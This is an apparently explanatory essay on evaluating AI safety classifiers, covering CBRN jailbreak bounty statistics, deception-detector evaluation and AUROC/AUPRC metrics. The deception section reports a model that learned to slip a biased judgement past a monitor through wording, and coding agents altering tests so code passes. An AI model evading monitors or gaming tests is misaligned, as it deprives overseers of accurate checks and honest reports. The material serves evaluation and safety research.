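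- The **two-stage cascade** screens everything with a small classifier and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
- The **production system** does the screening with a linear probe, a very cheap detector that reads the guarded model's internal activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

The production system costs 3.5% as much to run as the older design.

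To choose thresholds, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They set the older design, the exchange classifier, and the cascade's second stage (when used alone) to each refuse 0.1% of these conversations. They set the cascade's first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming instead. The WildChat conversations are presumed negatives. If 0.01% of them were truly harmful, and a classifier caught all of the harmful ones, a tenth of its refusals would be correct.

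A threshold chosen on one company's traffic may produce a different refusal rate on another's. Three designs shared a target rate of 0.1%, but their rates differed by up to a factor of two in their first week on Claude's traffic: the older design refused 0.073% of queries, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the cascade 0.036%.

For the production system, the researchers ran a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the classifier scored live traffic but its verdicts had no effect on users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is about as good an estimate of the false positive rate on ordinary traffic as an evaluator can get without expert labels. It comes from a month of queries by the model's real users, so sampling error is negligible. However, it is an average over all users. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 classifiers raised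 refusals more noticeably on chemistry-related queries, and the refusal rate on those queries matters more to a chemist than the average.

The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues' table gives for the older design, but higher than the rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade. Their text instead compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold.

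The 0.38% is a poor baseline for other reasons too. It amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. It also came from a classifier for chemical weapons alone, and it is a share of conversations, whereas the 0.05% is a share of queries. If a conversation has ten queries and refusals occur at random, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.5% of conversations. Refusals probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but the difference in units alone could account for much of the gap.

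### Counting vulnerabilities

To measure how much harm each system would miss, the researchers ran a bounty programme for each design. Red-teamers had eight CBRN questions. The rubric grading followed the 2025 method, and the threshold was again half the unguarded model's score. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it cleared this threshold on more than five of the eight questions. The high-risk vulnerability discovery rate is the number of such attacks per thousand red-teaming queries.

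The discovery rate measures how hard people have to search before they find a reliable way past the system, whereas recall is an average over a set of harmful cases. A system could block 99.9% of attacks and still have one vulnerability that anybody can use once it is public. For weapons, where a single determined user matters more than the average one, the discovery rate is arguably closer to what Anthropic wants to know.

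The counts are tiny, though. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k finds is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the expected number. A 95% interval runs from the λ at which a count as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance to the λ at which a count as low has a 2.5% chance. For the production system, with a single find, the lower limit solves 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives 0.025, and the upper limit solves e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives 5.57. Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The same calculation for all four systems gives:

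| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Refusals on Claude traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

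All four intervals overlap, and the production system's interval contains the point estimates of the other three. Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, so the largest gap should be tested directly. At the older design's rate, red-teamers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in the production system's 198,000 queries, and they found one. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the production system would account for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The counts therefore don't establish Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the production system is the most robust of the four.

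There is somewhat better evidence that the newer designs as a group beat the older one. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in their favour between 4% and 5% of the time. They also refused less traffic, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the improvement. But the production system refuses about 40% more traffic than the cascade, which may explain some of its apparent advantage over the cascade.

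Even these intervals are too narrow, because the queries are not independent. The production system's red-teamers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, and most attempts were presumably small variations on the one before. Someone who finds one vulnerability may soon find related ones. If the older design's 13 vulnerabilities came from five separate discoveries, the upper end of its interval would be about seven times the lower end, rather than about three times.

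For the denominator, the researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the programme's access for other purposes. The denominator therefore depends on the classifier under test. A classifier that refuses less will exclude more users, so it will look easier to break for a given number of finds.

Conditions also changed between campaigns. Red-teamers attacked the older design and the exchange classifier under one version of the programme, and the cascade and the production system under a later one. For the later version, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave red-teamers sample questions with their rubrics. These changes should have helped the red-teamers, which makes the low rates for the later systems more impressive. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks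 that worked on fewer questions. An attack that answers six of the eight still counts as high-risk, so red-teamers had less reason to report some of the attacks the rate is supposed to count. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect the change of model to matter little for the older design and the exchange classifier, because the 2025 work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

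They offer two further kinds of evidence, the first of which is the time that red-teamers reported needing. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gave, after 27 hours on average, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average to find. The one in the production system took 30, which the researchers describe as the longest minimum discovery time of any system. Comparing minimums is misleading here because the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if all 14 were equally hard to make, so the measure favours whichever system has the fewest finds.

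Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the production system. The older design's record was four in 695,000 queries. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 queries is 1.1, and a Poisson count with that mean is zero about 32% of the time. The cascade shows that a clean record can be weak evidence. Over nearly three times as many queries, no red-teamer in its bounty programme found an attack that made it answer all the questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

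The production system may well be the best of the four, because it has the lowest observed rate and is by far the cheapest. But the evidence for its cost and refusal rate is much stronger than the evidence for its robustness. Cost and refusals can be measured on ordinary traffic from millions of people, while testing robustness requires serious attacks, which only a few people can mount.

### Deception, where the label is in doubt

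An expert can read an answer about weapons and judge whether it would help. Deception is harder to label because the label depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. The paper describes three ways a constructed case can fail to match its label.

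The behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs is doing something else, because the bluff depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical terms, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might merely have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, since the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further experiments could tell. Such experiments would change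 what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too. (For the dog, the equivalent is to act sceptical and see whether it tries something else.)

The model may be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security incident at a facility, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and included stage directions about its rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK's method would label this dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what the prompt writer's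 job was, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so these answers don't prove that the model treated the scene as fiction while it was replying.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and call it a lie if the model contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. The effect disappeared when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The plain instruction seems to have changed what Gemini believed it was, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

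Mislabelled cases like these can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose that 60 of 100 constructed "deceptions" are really role-play. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag only the other 40, so its measured recall would be 40%. A detector that responded to any talk of secrets and cover-ups might get 100%. The evaluator would then choose the wrong detector, much as the evaluator using topic labels chose the topic detector over the perfect harm detector.

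Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems and found all of them worthwhile but none sufficient.

An evaluator could ignore intent and test for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be untrue. Falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising. But "known" still refers to a belief, so all three problems remain in a slightly different form. For example, it is unclear whether a model that is knowingly playing a part is stating falsehoods. The target may also be too narrow, since the loan model misled its monitor through its choice of tone, perhaps without making any false statements.

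Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that the response should be labelled deceptive, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for the models of 2025. The negative labels are less reliable, because this method labels as honest any deception that the model does not spell out. A detector that only spots deceptive language in the reasoning would therefore score perfectly. The evaluation could not show whether a detector works on unspoken deception, which a more capable model might learn to practise.

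Researchers can also train deception into a model. One technique is to train the model on many documents that present a false claim as true, so that the evaluator knows in advance what the model believes. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about this technique but became less so. Training may only teach the model to say certain things, and an earlier study found that implanted beliefs do not always take hold, especially if they are implausible. The researcher therefore has to check whether the model holds the belief, which was the original problem. Training the model to hide the belief makes this check harder, although the belief may be detectable if it affects the model's other behaviour.

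Some misbehaviour arises on its own, for instance when a coding agent alters a test so that its program passes. Such cases look less like a performance, and actions are better evidence of belief than words. But each case has more possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues expect labelling them to be at least as hard as labelling constructed cases. They thought it quite possible that the models of the time showed no strategic deception at all in natural settings. They still see practical value in a detector for specific, observable misbehaviour, though this is a different target from strategic deception.

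The last option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, nobody could tell whether this had worked, and that a company would need to know before it paused a deployment based on the detector's output. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

### Known harms and difficult positives

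Constructed positives are good at revealing failures when their labels are correct. If a classifier misses 20 of 50 cases that an expert confirms as harmful, it has a real weakness that its developers can work on. A high score is harder to interpret because it depends on which cases the evaluator thought to make.

Suppose an evaluator constructs 200 positives, 150 of them blatant requests and 50 subtle ones. The classifier catches 98% of the blatant cases and 60% of the subtle ones, or 177 in all, for a recall of 88.5% with a 95% interval of about 83% to 92%. Now suppose that the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example consist of 30 blatant cases, 50 subtle ones and 20 of a kind that nobody constructed. If the classifier catches a fifth of that last group, it catches about 63 of the 100. This true recall is far below the interval because the interval accounts only for the sampling error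 from drawing 200 cases, and adding more cases in the same proportions would not bring the estimate closer.

Reporting recall separately for each kind of case would let an evaluator who knew the natural mix reweight the results. The same evaluator could account for the missing kind by assuming that the classifier catches none of it or all of it, which gives a range of 59% to 79% for overall recall. But learning the mix requires natural positives. Without them, the most defensible result to report is the recall for each kind of harm tested.

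Researchers in drug safety have faced the same problem for longer. Norén and colleagues list a lack of difficult positive controls, meaning known positive cases that are hard to recognise, among the pitfalls that make tests of rare-event systems too optimistic. *Zoo or Savannah?* (Norén, Caster and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same lead author, shows how much the choice of positive controls can matter. It compares two ways of finding harmful drug reactions in the World Health Organization's database of case reports. One counts the reports that mention a given drug and reaction together. The other, disproportionality analysis, measures whether the pair appears more often than expected from the rest of the database.

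The first test used 16,811 well-established reactions, taken from the official product information for European medicines. Simple counting outperformed disproportionality analysis, with an AUROC of 0.739 against 0.622. The second test used 264 reactions that regulators had only begun to investigate around 2004, with the database restored to its state at that time. Disproportionality analysis did better on these, with 0.736 against 0.707. Both differences were statistically significant. Counting did better on the established reactions because people report a reaction more once they have heard of it. In August 2010, when the public first heard that narcolepsy might be linked to the flu vaccine Pandemrix, the database held three reports of it. By June 2014 it held 752, enough for almost any method to detect the problem.

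Developers have trained their classifiers on well-known attacks and harms, so a test set full of them may favour a classifier that has memorised old cases over one that would recognise new ones. To guard against this, Sharma and colleagues kept whole kinds of attack out of the training data, and in one of their tests Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. Both precautions make the positives harder to detect, but the cases still come from people who were trying to break a safeguard. Red-teaming is unlikely to produce harms that involve no attacker, such as a model gently confirming a user's delusion over fifty messages.

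Natural cases that an existing classifier missed but that were found another way, such as through a user's complaint, are a good source of difficult positives. But if evaluators choose cases because the current classifier missed them, its recall on those cases is zero by construction, and almost any rival will look like an improvement.

Restoring past conditions, as Norén and colleagues did, avoids that problem. An evaluator could also freeze several classifiers at some date, wait for new kinds of harm to emerge, and test all of them on the earliest examples. Running today's classifiers on old cases would avoid the wait, but Norén and colleagues caution that retrospective tests don't work for human experts, who already know how the old cases turned out. Such tests may also fail for a classifier built on a recent language model, whose training data may describe the harm.

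## What AUROC and AUPRC measure when positives are rare

Evaluators who don't want to choose a threshold usually report the area under a curve that covers all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Both can be misleading when harm is rare. For example, two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ thirtyfold in how much harm they catch at a realistic false positive rate (FPR).

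### Building a ROC curve

Suppose a classifier scores eight outputs, three harmful and five harmless. The table sorts them by score. Each row gives the results when the classifier flags that output and everything above it.

| Score | True label | Recall | FPR | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | harmful | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 | harmless | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.80 | harmful | 67% | 20% | 67% |
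| 0.60 | harmless | 67% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.50 | harmless | 67% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.40 | harmful | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.20 | harmless | 100% | 80% | 43% |
| 0.10 | harmless | 100% | 100% | 38% |

The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by a third for each harmful output and moves right by a fifth for each harmless one, until the classifier flags everything. The area under the curve consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.73.

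Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three harmful and five harmless outputs make 15 pairs of one harmful and one harmless output. The harmful output at 0.95 outscores all five harmless ones, the one at 0.80 outscores four, and the one at 0.40 outscores two. That is 11 pairs out of 15, or 0.73. The methods agree because each column belongs to one harmless output, and the column's height is the share of harmful outputs that outscore that harmless output. Ties count as half, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

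AUROC is popular partly because it needs no threshold. It also doesn't change with prevalence, since adding more harmless outputs of the same kind leaves the share of correctly ordered pairs about the same. An evaluator can therefore compute it on an enriched test set, such as 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs, as long as each group resembles its counterpart in real traffic.

### Equal AUROCs, unequal recall

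AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a harmful and a harmless output, including pairs that only affect results at thresholds nobody would use. Consider two hypothetical classifiers with an AUROC of 0.75. The "split" classifier ranks half of the harmful outputs above everything else and scatters the other half at random among the harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The "smooth" classifier's scores follow a standard normal distribution for harmless outputs and the same distribution shifted up by d for harmful ones. The difference between a harmful and a harmless score then has a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUROC of 0.75 requires d ≈ 0.95.

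For an FPR of 0.1%, the smooth classifier's threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is 2.14 standard deviations above the harmful average, and only 1.6% of harmful exchanges score that high. In the running example, both classifiers raise about 1,000 false alarms at this FPR, but the split classifier catches 50 of the 100 harmful exchanges and the smooth one catches one or two. The smooth classifier does better only at FPRs above about 27%, or about 270,000 false alarms per million exchanges.

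Even a very high AUROC is compatible with modest recall. For classifiers with normal scores like the smooth one's:

| AUROC | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.01% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 74% |

Scores with other distributions can do much worse. Suppose a classifier ranks 1,000 harmless exchanges, perhaps news reports about weapons, above all 100 harmful ones, and ranks everything else below the harmful ones. Each harmful exchange outscores 99.9% of harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.999, but the operator has to accept 1,000 false alarms before catching any harmful exchange. This failure barely lowers the AUROC because the area under the ROC curve below 0.1% FPR is at most 0.001.

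### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. In the list of eight outputs, precision is 100%, 67% and 50% at the thresholds that just catch the first, second and third harmful output. Averaging these three values is a common way to estimate AUPRC, and here it gives 0.72.

Each point on a ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve, since both come from the same counts of hits and errors. But joining points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines gives the wrong area. In an example from *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), one threshold catches 5 harmful cases with 5 false positives, and a lower one catches 10 with 30. Between these thresholds, each additional case caught adds an average of 5 false positives, so a threshold that catches 7 should have about 15 false positives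 and a precision of 32%. A straight line would put the precision at 40%. The error can be very large when the known points are far apart. For one curve that Davis and Goadrich drew from a single point, straight lines gave an area of 0.50 instead of 0.031.

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the prevalence of the test set. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, because at any threshold the flagged outputs contain the same share of harm as the rest. The AUPRCs of the split and smooth classifiers also fall as harm becomes rarer, but by very different amounts:

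| Prevalence in the test set | Split classifier | Smooth classifier | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

An AUPRC therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the prevalence, and one from a balanced test set is almost useless for predicting performance on live traffic. An evaluator can use the recall and FPR at each threshold to recalculate precision at the expected prevalence, but needs many harmless outputs to measure a low FPR. With only 1,000 of them, the smallest nonzero FPR the evaluator can measure is 0.1%.

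### The case for AUPRC

Davis and Goadrich argue that precision-recall curves are more informative when one class greatly outnumbers the other. If there are a million negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate, but precision can fall sharply because it depends on the ratio of false positives to true positives. They construct two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first has an AUROC of 0.813 and the second 0.875, so an evaluator using AUROC would choose the second. But the first has an AUPRC of 0.514 and the second only 0.038, because the first puts more than half of the positives near the top.

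They also prove that one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two classifiers differently only when the classifiers' curves cross, as they do for the split and smooth classifiers. Choosing a metric then means deciding which part of the curve matters.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, but one ranked more positives at the very top. That classifier had the higher AUPRC, both with equal numbers of positives and negatives and with ten negatives per positive. The ROC plot looked the same at both ratios, but the other classifier's precision at 50% recall fell from about 75% with equal numbers to about 25% with ten negatives per positive.

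They found the same problem with real data when they retested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. One test set contained 111 true genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but the best AUPRC, 0.106. At one threshold, MiRFinder found a quarter of the true genes, and a quarter of the candidates it predicted to be genes were correct. None of the other programs came close to matching this.

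*The precision* (2015), a paper in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, recommends AUPRC over AUROC for rare diseases in general. It reports that a test's precision had a correlation of 0.995 with AUPRC and 0.724 with AUROC. This is weak support for such a broad recommendation because AUPRC is itself an average of precisions.

### How each area weighs a ranking mistake

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

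Their argument starts from two formulas. Draw a harmful output at random and let t be its score. With t as the threshold:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

E means the average over all harmful outputs. In the list of eight, the FPRs at the three harmful outputs are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.27, so AUROC is 0.73. In the formula for AUPRC, (1 − prevalence) × FPR / flag rate is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus precision. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC divides each FPR by the flag rate, which gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the list, where the flag rate is low.

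McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest ranking mistake, a harmless output placed directly above a harmful one. Correcting it raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs. The list of eight has two such mistakes, and fixing either one corrects one of the 15 harmful-harmless pairs, which raises AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. The effect on AUPRC depends on which mistake is fixed. Swapping the outputs scored 0.90 and 0.80 raises it from 0.72 to 0.83, while swapping those scored 0.50 and 0.40 raises it to 0.76.

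The higher mistake usually matters more to AUPRC, but not always, contrary to what they state as a theorem. If a harmless output is at rank k and the output directly below it is the j-th harmful one from the top, swapping them adds j / (k(k + 1)) to the precision at that harmful output. This gain usually shrinks further down the list. But in a ranking of four harmless outputs, three harmful, one harmless and one harmful, fixing the upper mistake adds 1/20 and fixing the lower one adds 1/18. Exceptions occur only when precision rises further down the list, as it does for a classifier whose top scores are mostly false alarms.

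In an ordinary ranking, AUPRC gives much more weight to improvements near the top. In the running example, moving a harmful exchange from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.005 to AUPRC, while moving the 90th harmful exchange from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000 adds less than a millionth.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter most, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They also respond to the common complaint that AUROC looks too high on rare events, arguing that its size doesn't matter for choosing between models as long as it increases with the right improvements. This is correct, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a classifier is good enough to deploy.

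Their case for AUROC as the neutral choice is weaker. They recommend it when nothing is known about deployment, because it favours no part of the ranking. But an evaluator of harm classifiers usually knows that harm is rare and that the operator won't flag a third of the traffic. Weighting all thresholds equally gives most of the weight to thresholds the operator has already ruled out.

### Groups with different prevalence

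McDermott and colleagues also raise a fairness concern. They prove that if harm is rare enough in one group relative to another, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the group where harm is more common. They assume that the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the group where harm is rarer, and acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive.

To test the idea, they simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and improved a model step by step. At each step, one procedure corrected whichever mistake raised the chosen metric most, and another tried 15 random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the best. Both groups improved together when the metric was AUROC, but with AUPRC the 5% group improved much more, and under reshuffling the 1% group's ranking got worse. But the reshuffling runs had only 100 cases per group, so the 1% group had about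 one positive.

McDermott and colleagues also trained models on four public datasets, covering income, re-offending, law school and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, choosing models by AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than choosing by AUROC did. They describe this effect as mild. The rank correlation between its size and the difference in prevalence was 0.905, but this was calculated from only eight comparisons.

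For harm classifiers, the groups could be kinds of harm. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example are about weapons and 20 involve delusions. A classifier ranks the weapons cases at the top and scatters the delusion cases at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 and an AUPRC of 0.80. Its developers then improve it so that only 10,000 harmless exchanges, 1% of the traffic, outscore the delusion cases. AUROC rises to 0.998, but AUPRC rises only to 0.802. A team that chose models by AUPRC would see almost no reason to keep the improvement.

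### AUROC in high-stakes decisions

Governments also use AUROC to defend tools that affect people's lives. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick et al., 2023) examines such tools in US prisons, child welfare and schools. One is PATTERN, which the Department of Justice uses to predict whether people released from federal prison will be arrested again or returned to custody. Its developers called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUROCs were about 15% higher than the average for those tools. The department also cited nearly equal AUROCs for different racial groups as evidence that PATTERN was neutral.

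Neither conclusion follows, because a prisoner's risk category depends on thresholds, which the department has changed repeatedly, and AUROC does not take them into account. Two groups can have equal AUROCs but very different false positive rates at the threshold in use. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but move many people into a lower risk category. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that setting thresholds is a policy decision about whose errors matter, and that relying on AUROC hides this decision behind work that appears technical.

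Their critique also compares AUROC with accuracy. In one example with ten cases, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.88 gets at most 80% of cases right at any threshold, while another with an AUROC of 0.84 gets 90% right at best. They also warn that AUROC estimates vary widely when one class is rare.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues, some of whom build school dropout predictors, replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024). They accept many of the problems but say that most would arise with any single metric. Accuracy, for example, doesn't measure whether scores are realistic probabilities either. They also object to using accuracy as the standard for judging AUROC, and for rare harms they are clearly right, since accuracy is itself unreliable when classes are unbalanced.

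Both sides are partly right about sampling error. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' warning holds for a test set of fixed size, where greater imbalance means fewer positives. But the number of positives matters most. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.9 measured on 100 harmful outputs has a margin of error of about ±0.04, whether there are 100 harmless outputs or a million. With ten harmful outputs, it is about ±0.13, however many harmless ones there are. Accuracy on a random test set is a simple proportion, so its margin of error also has a textbook formula. Baker and colleagues are therefore right that AUROC has such a formula but wrong that accuracy doesn't.

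Baker and colleagues' best argument for AUROC is practical. Someone choosing among many models needs a number to rank them by, and a model that does well at only one threshold may fail when the data shift. This argument supports averaging over thresholds near the one in use, but not over thresholds that would flag half of all traffic. Baker and colleagues themselves suggest a partial AUROC, the area under a chosen section of the curve, which can leave those thresholds out.

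### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand raised a more fundamental objection in 2009. He showed that AUROC averages over different trade-offs between missed positives and false alarms for different classifiers. Each threshold suits a particular trade-off, so averaging over thresholds also averages over trade-offs. For example, if missing a harmful exchange is as bad as 11 false alarms, the operator should flag any exchange with at least a 1 in 12 chance of being harmful.

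To see why, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c. The best threshold is then the score at which the probability of harm equals c (assuming that higher scores mean a higher probability). Now calculate the operator's average cost per exchange at each such threshold, and average the results with weights equal to how often each score occurs in the traffic. With prevalence π, the result is:

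average cost = 2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC)

Ranking classifiers by AUROC is the same as ranking them by this average cost, but the weights in the average come from each classifier's own scores. In the running example, the split classifier gives all but 50 exchanges a probability of harm of about 1 in 20,000, so nearly all the weight falls on the assumption that one miss is as bad as about 20,000 false alarms. For the smooth classifier, 95% of the weight is spread over assumptions ranging from about 2,400 to 100,000 false alarms per miss. The two classifiers have the same AUROC, but under different assumptions about how bad a miss is, even though a miss is equally bad whichever classifier the operator buys.

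One answer is that AUROC can be interpreted without reference to costs, as the probability that a harmful output scores higher than a harmless one. This meaning is the same for every classifier. Another answer is that Hand's result assumes an operator who always picks the best threshold for the costs. If the operator instead flags a fixed share of the traffic, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected error rate is a constant minus 2π(1 − π) × AUROC, where π is the proportion of outputs that are harmful. The constant is the same for every classifier, so the inconsistency does not arise.

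These answers show that AUROC is coherent, but an operator still has little reason to care about it, because no operator picks a flag rate at random between 0 and 100%. Both AUROCs in the example give almost no weight to the trade-off of a review team that would read 11 false alarms to catch one harmful exchange. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same distribution of costs to every classifier, but somebody has to choose that distribution, and a default may be just as far from the operator's real costs.

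### Matching the metric to the job

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists pick a few promising molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC when misses are much worse than false alarms, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and mistakes near the top of the ranking won't affect who is missed. They also recommend AUROC when scarce help has to be shared fairly between groups. They see no harm in reporting both metrics in any of these cases.

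Harm classifiers don't fit this scheme well. It favors AUROC when misses are serious, and missing a request for weapon instructions could be disastrous, but it also assumes that the operator can tolerate a low threshold. With one harmful exchange in 10,000, even a 5% FPR means about 50,000 false alarms per million exchanges. An operator who blocks flagged replies therefore needs a high threshold, despite the danger of misses. For such a classifier, AUPRC at the real prevalence is the better of the two metrics, although a handful of top-ranked cases can dominate it and it can give little weight to the rarer kinds of harm.

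The answer changes for a classifier that only screens traffic for a more careful one. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage cascade passes on about 10% of traffic, so delusion cases ranked in the top 1% would reach the second stage. Ranking them there would add almost nothing to the first stage's AUPRC. It would raise the AUROC, but AUROC also depends on how well the classifier orders the other 90% of traffic, which never reaches the second stage.

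## Metrics tied to an operating point

Recall at a fixed FPR measures the share of harmful cases a classifier catches within the false alarm rate an operator can tolerate. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the FPR on harmless test cases reaches that limit, say 0.1%, and reports the recall there. At an FPR of 0.1%, the split classifier has a recall of 50% and the smooth one 1.6%, although their AUROCs are equal.

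Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to a chosen limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average recall over that range. With a limit of 0.1%, the average is 50% for the split classifier and about 0.9% for the smooth one. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, reports partial AUC alongside recall at a low FPR and argues that summarising a range is more stable. With a limit of 1%, though, nine tenths of the range lies above 0.1%, so the average is a poor guide for an operator who has to stay below 0.1%. Evaluators should also state the scale, since some software converts partial AUC so that random scores get 0.5. On that scale, the split classifier gets 0.75 with the 0.1% limit.

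### From privacy attacks to harm classifiers

Researchers who study privacy attacks adopted these metrics earlier. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a serious breach of privacy.

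A real attack had the same weakness as the second attack. This attack guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on that example is low. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attack is most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Its recall at 0.1% FPR was zero, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

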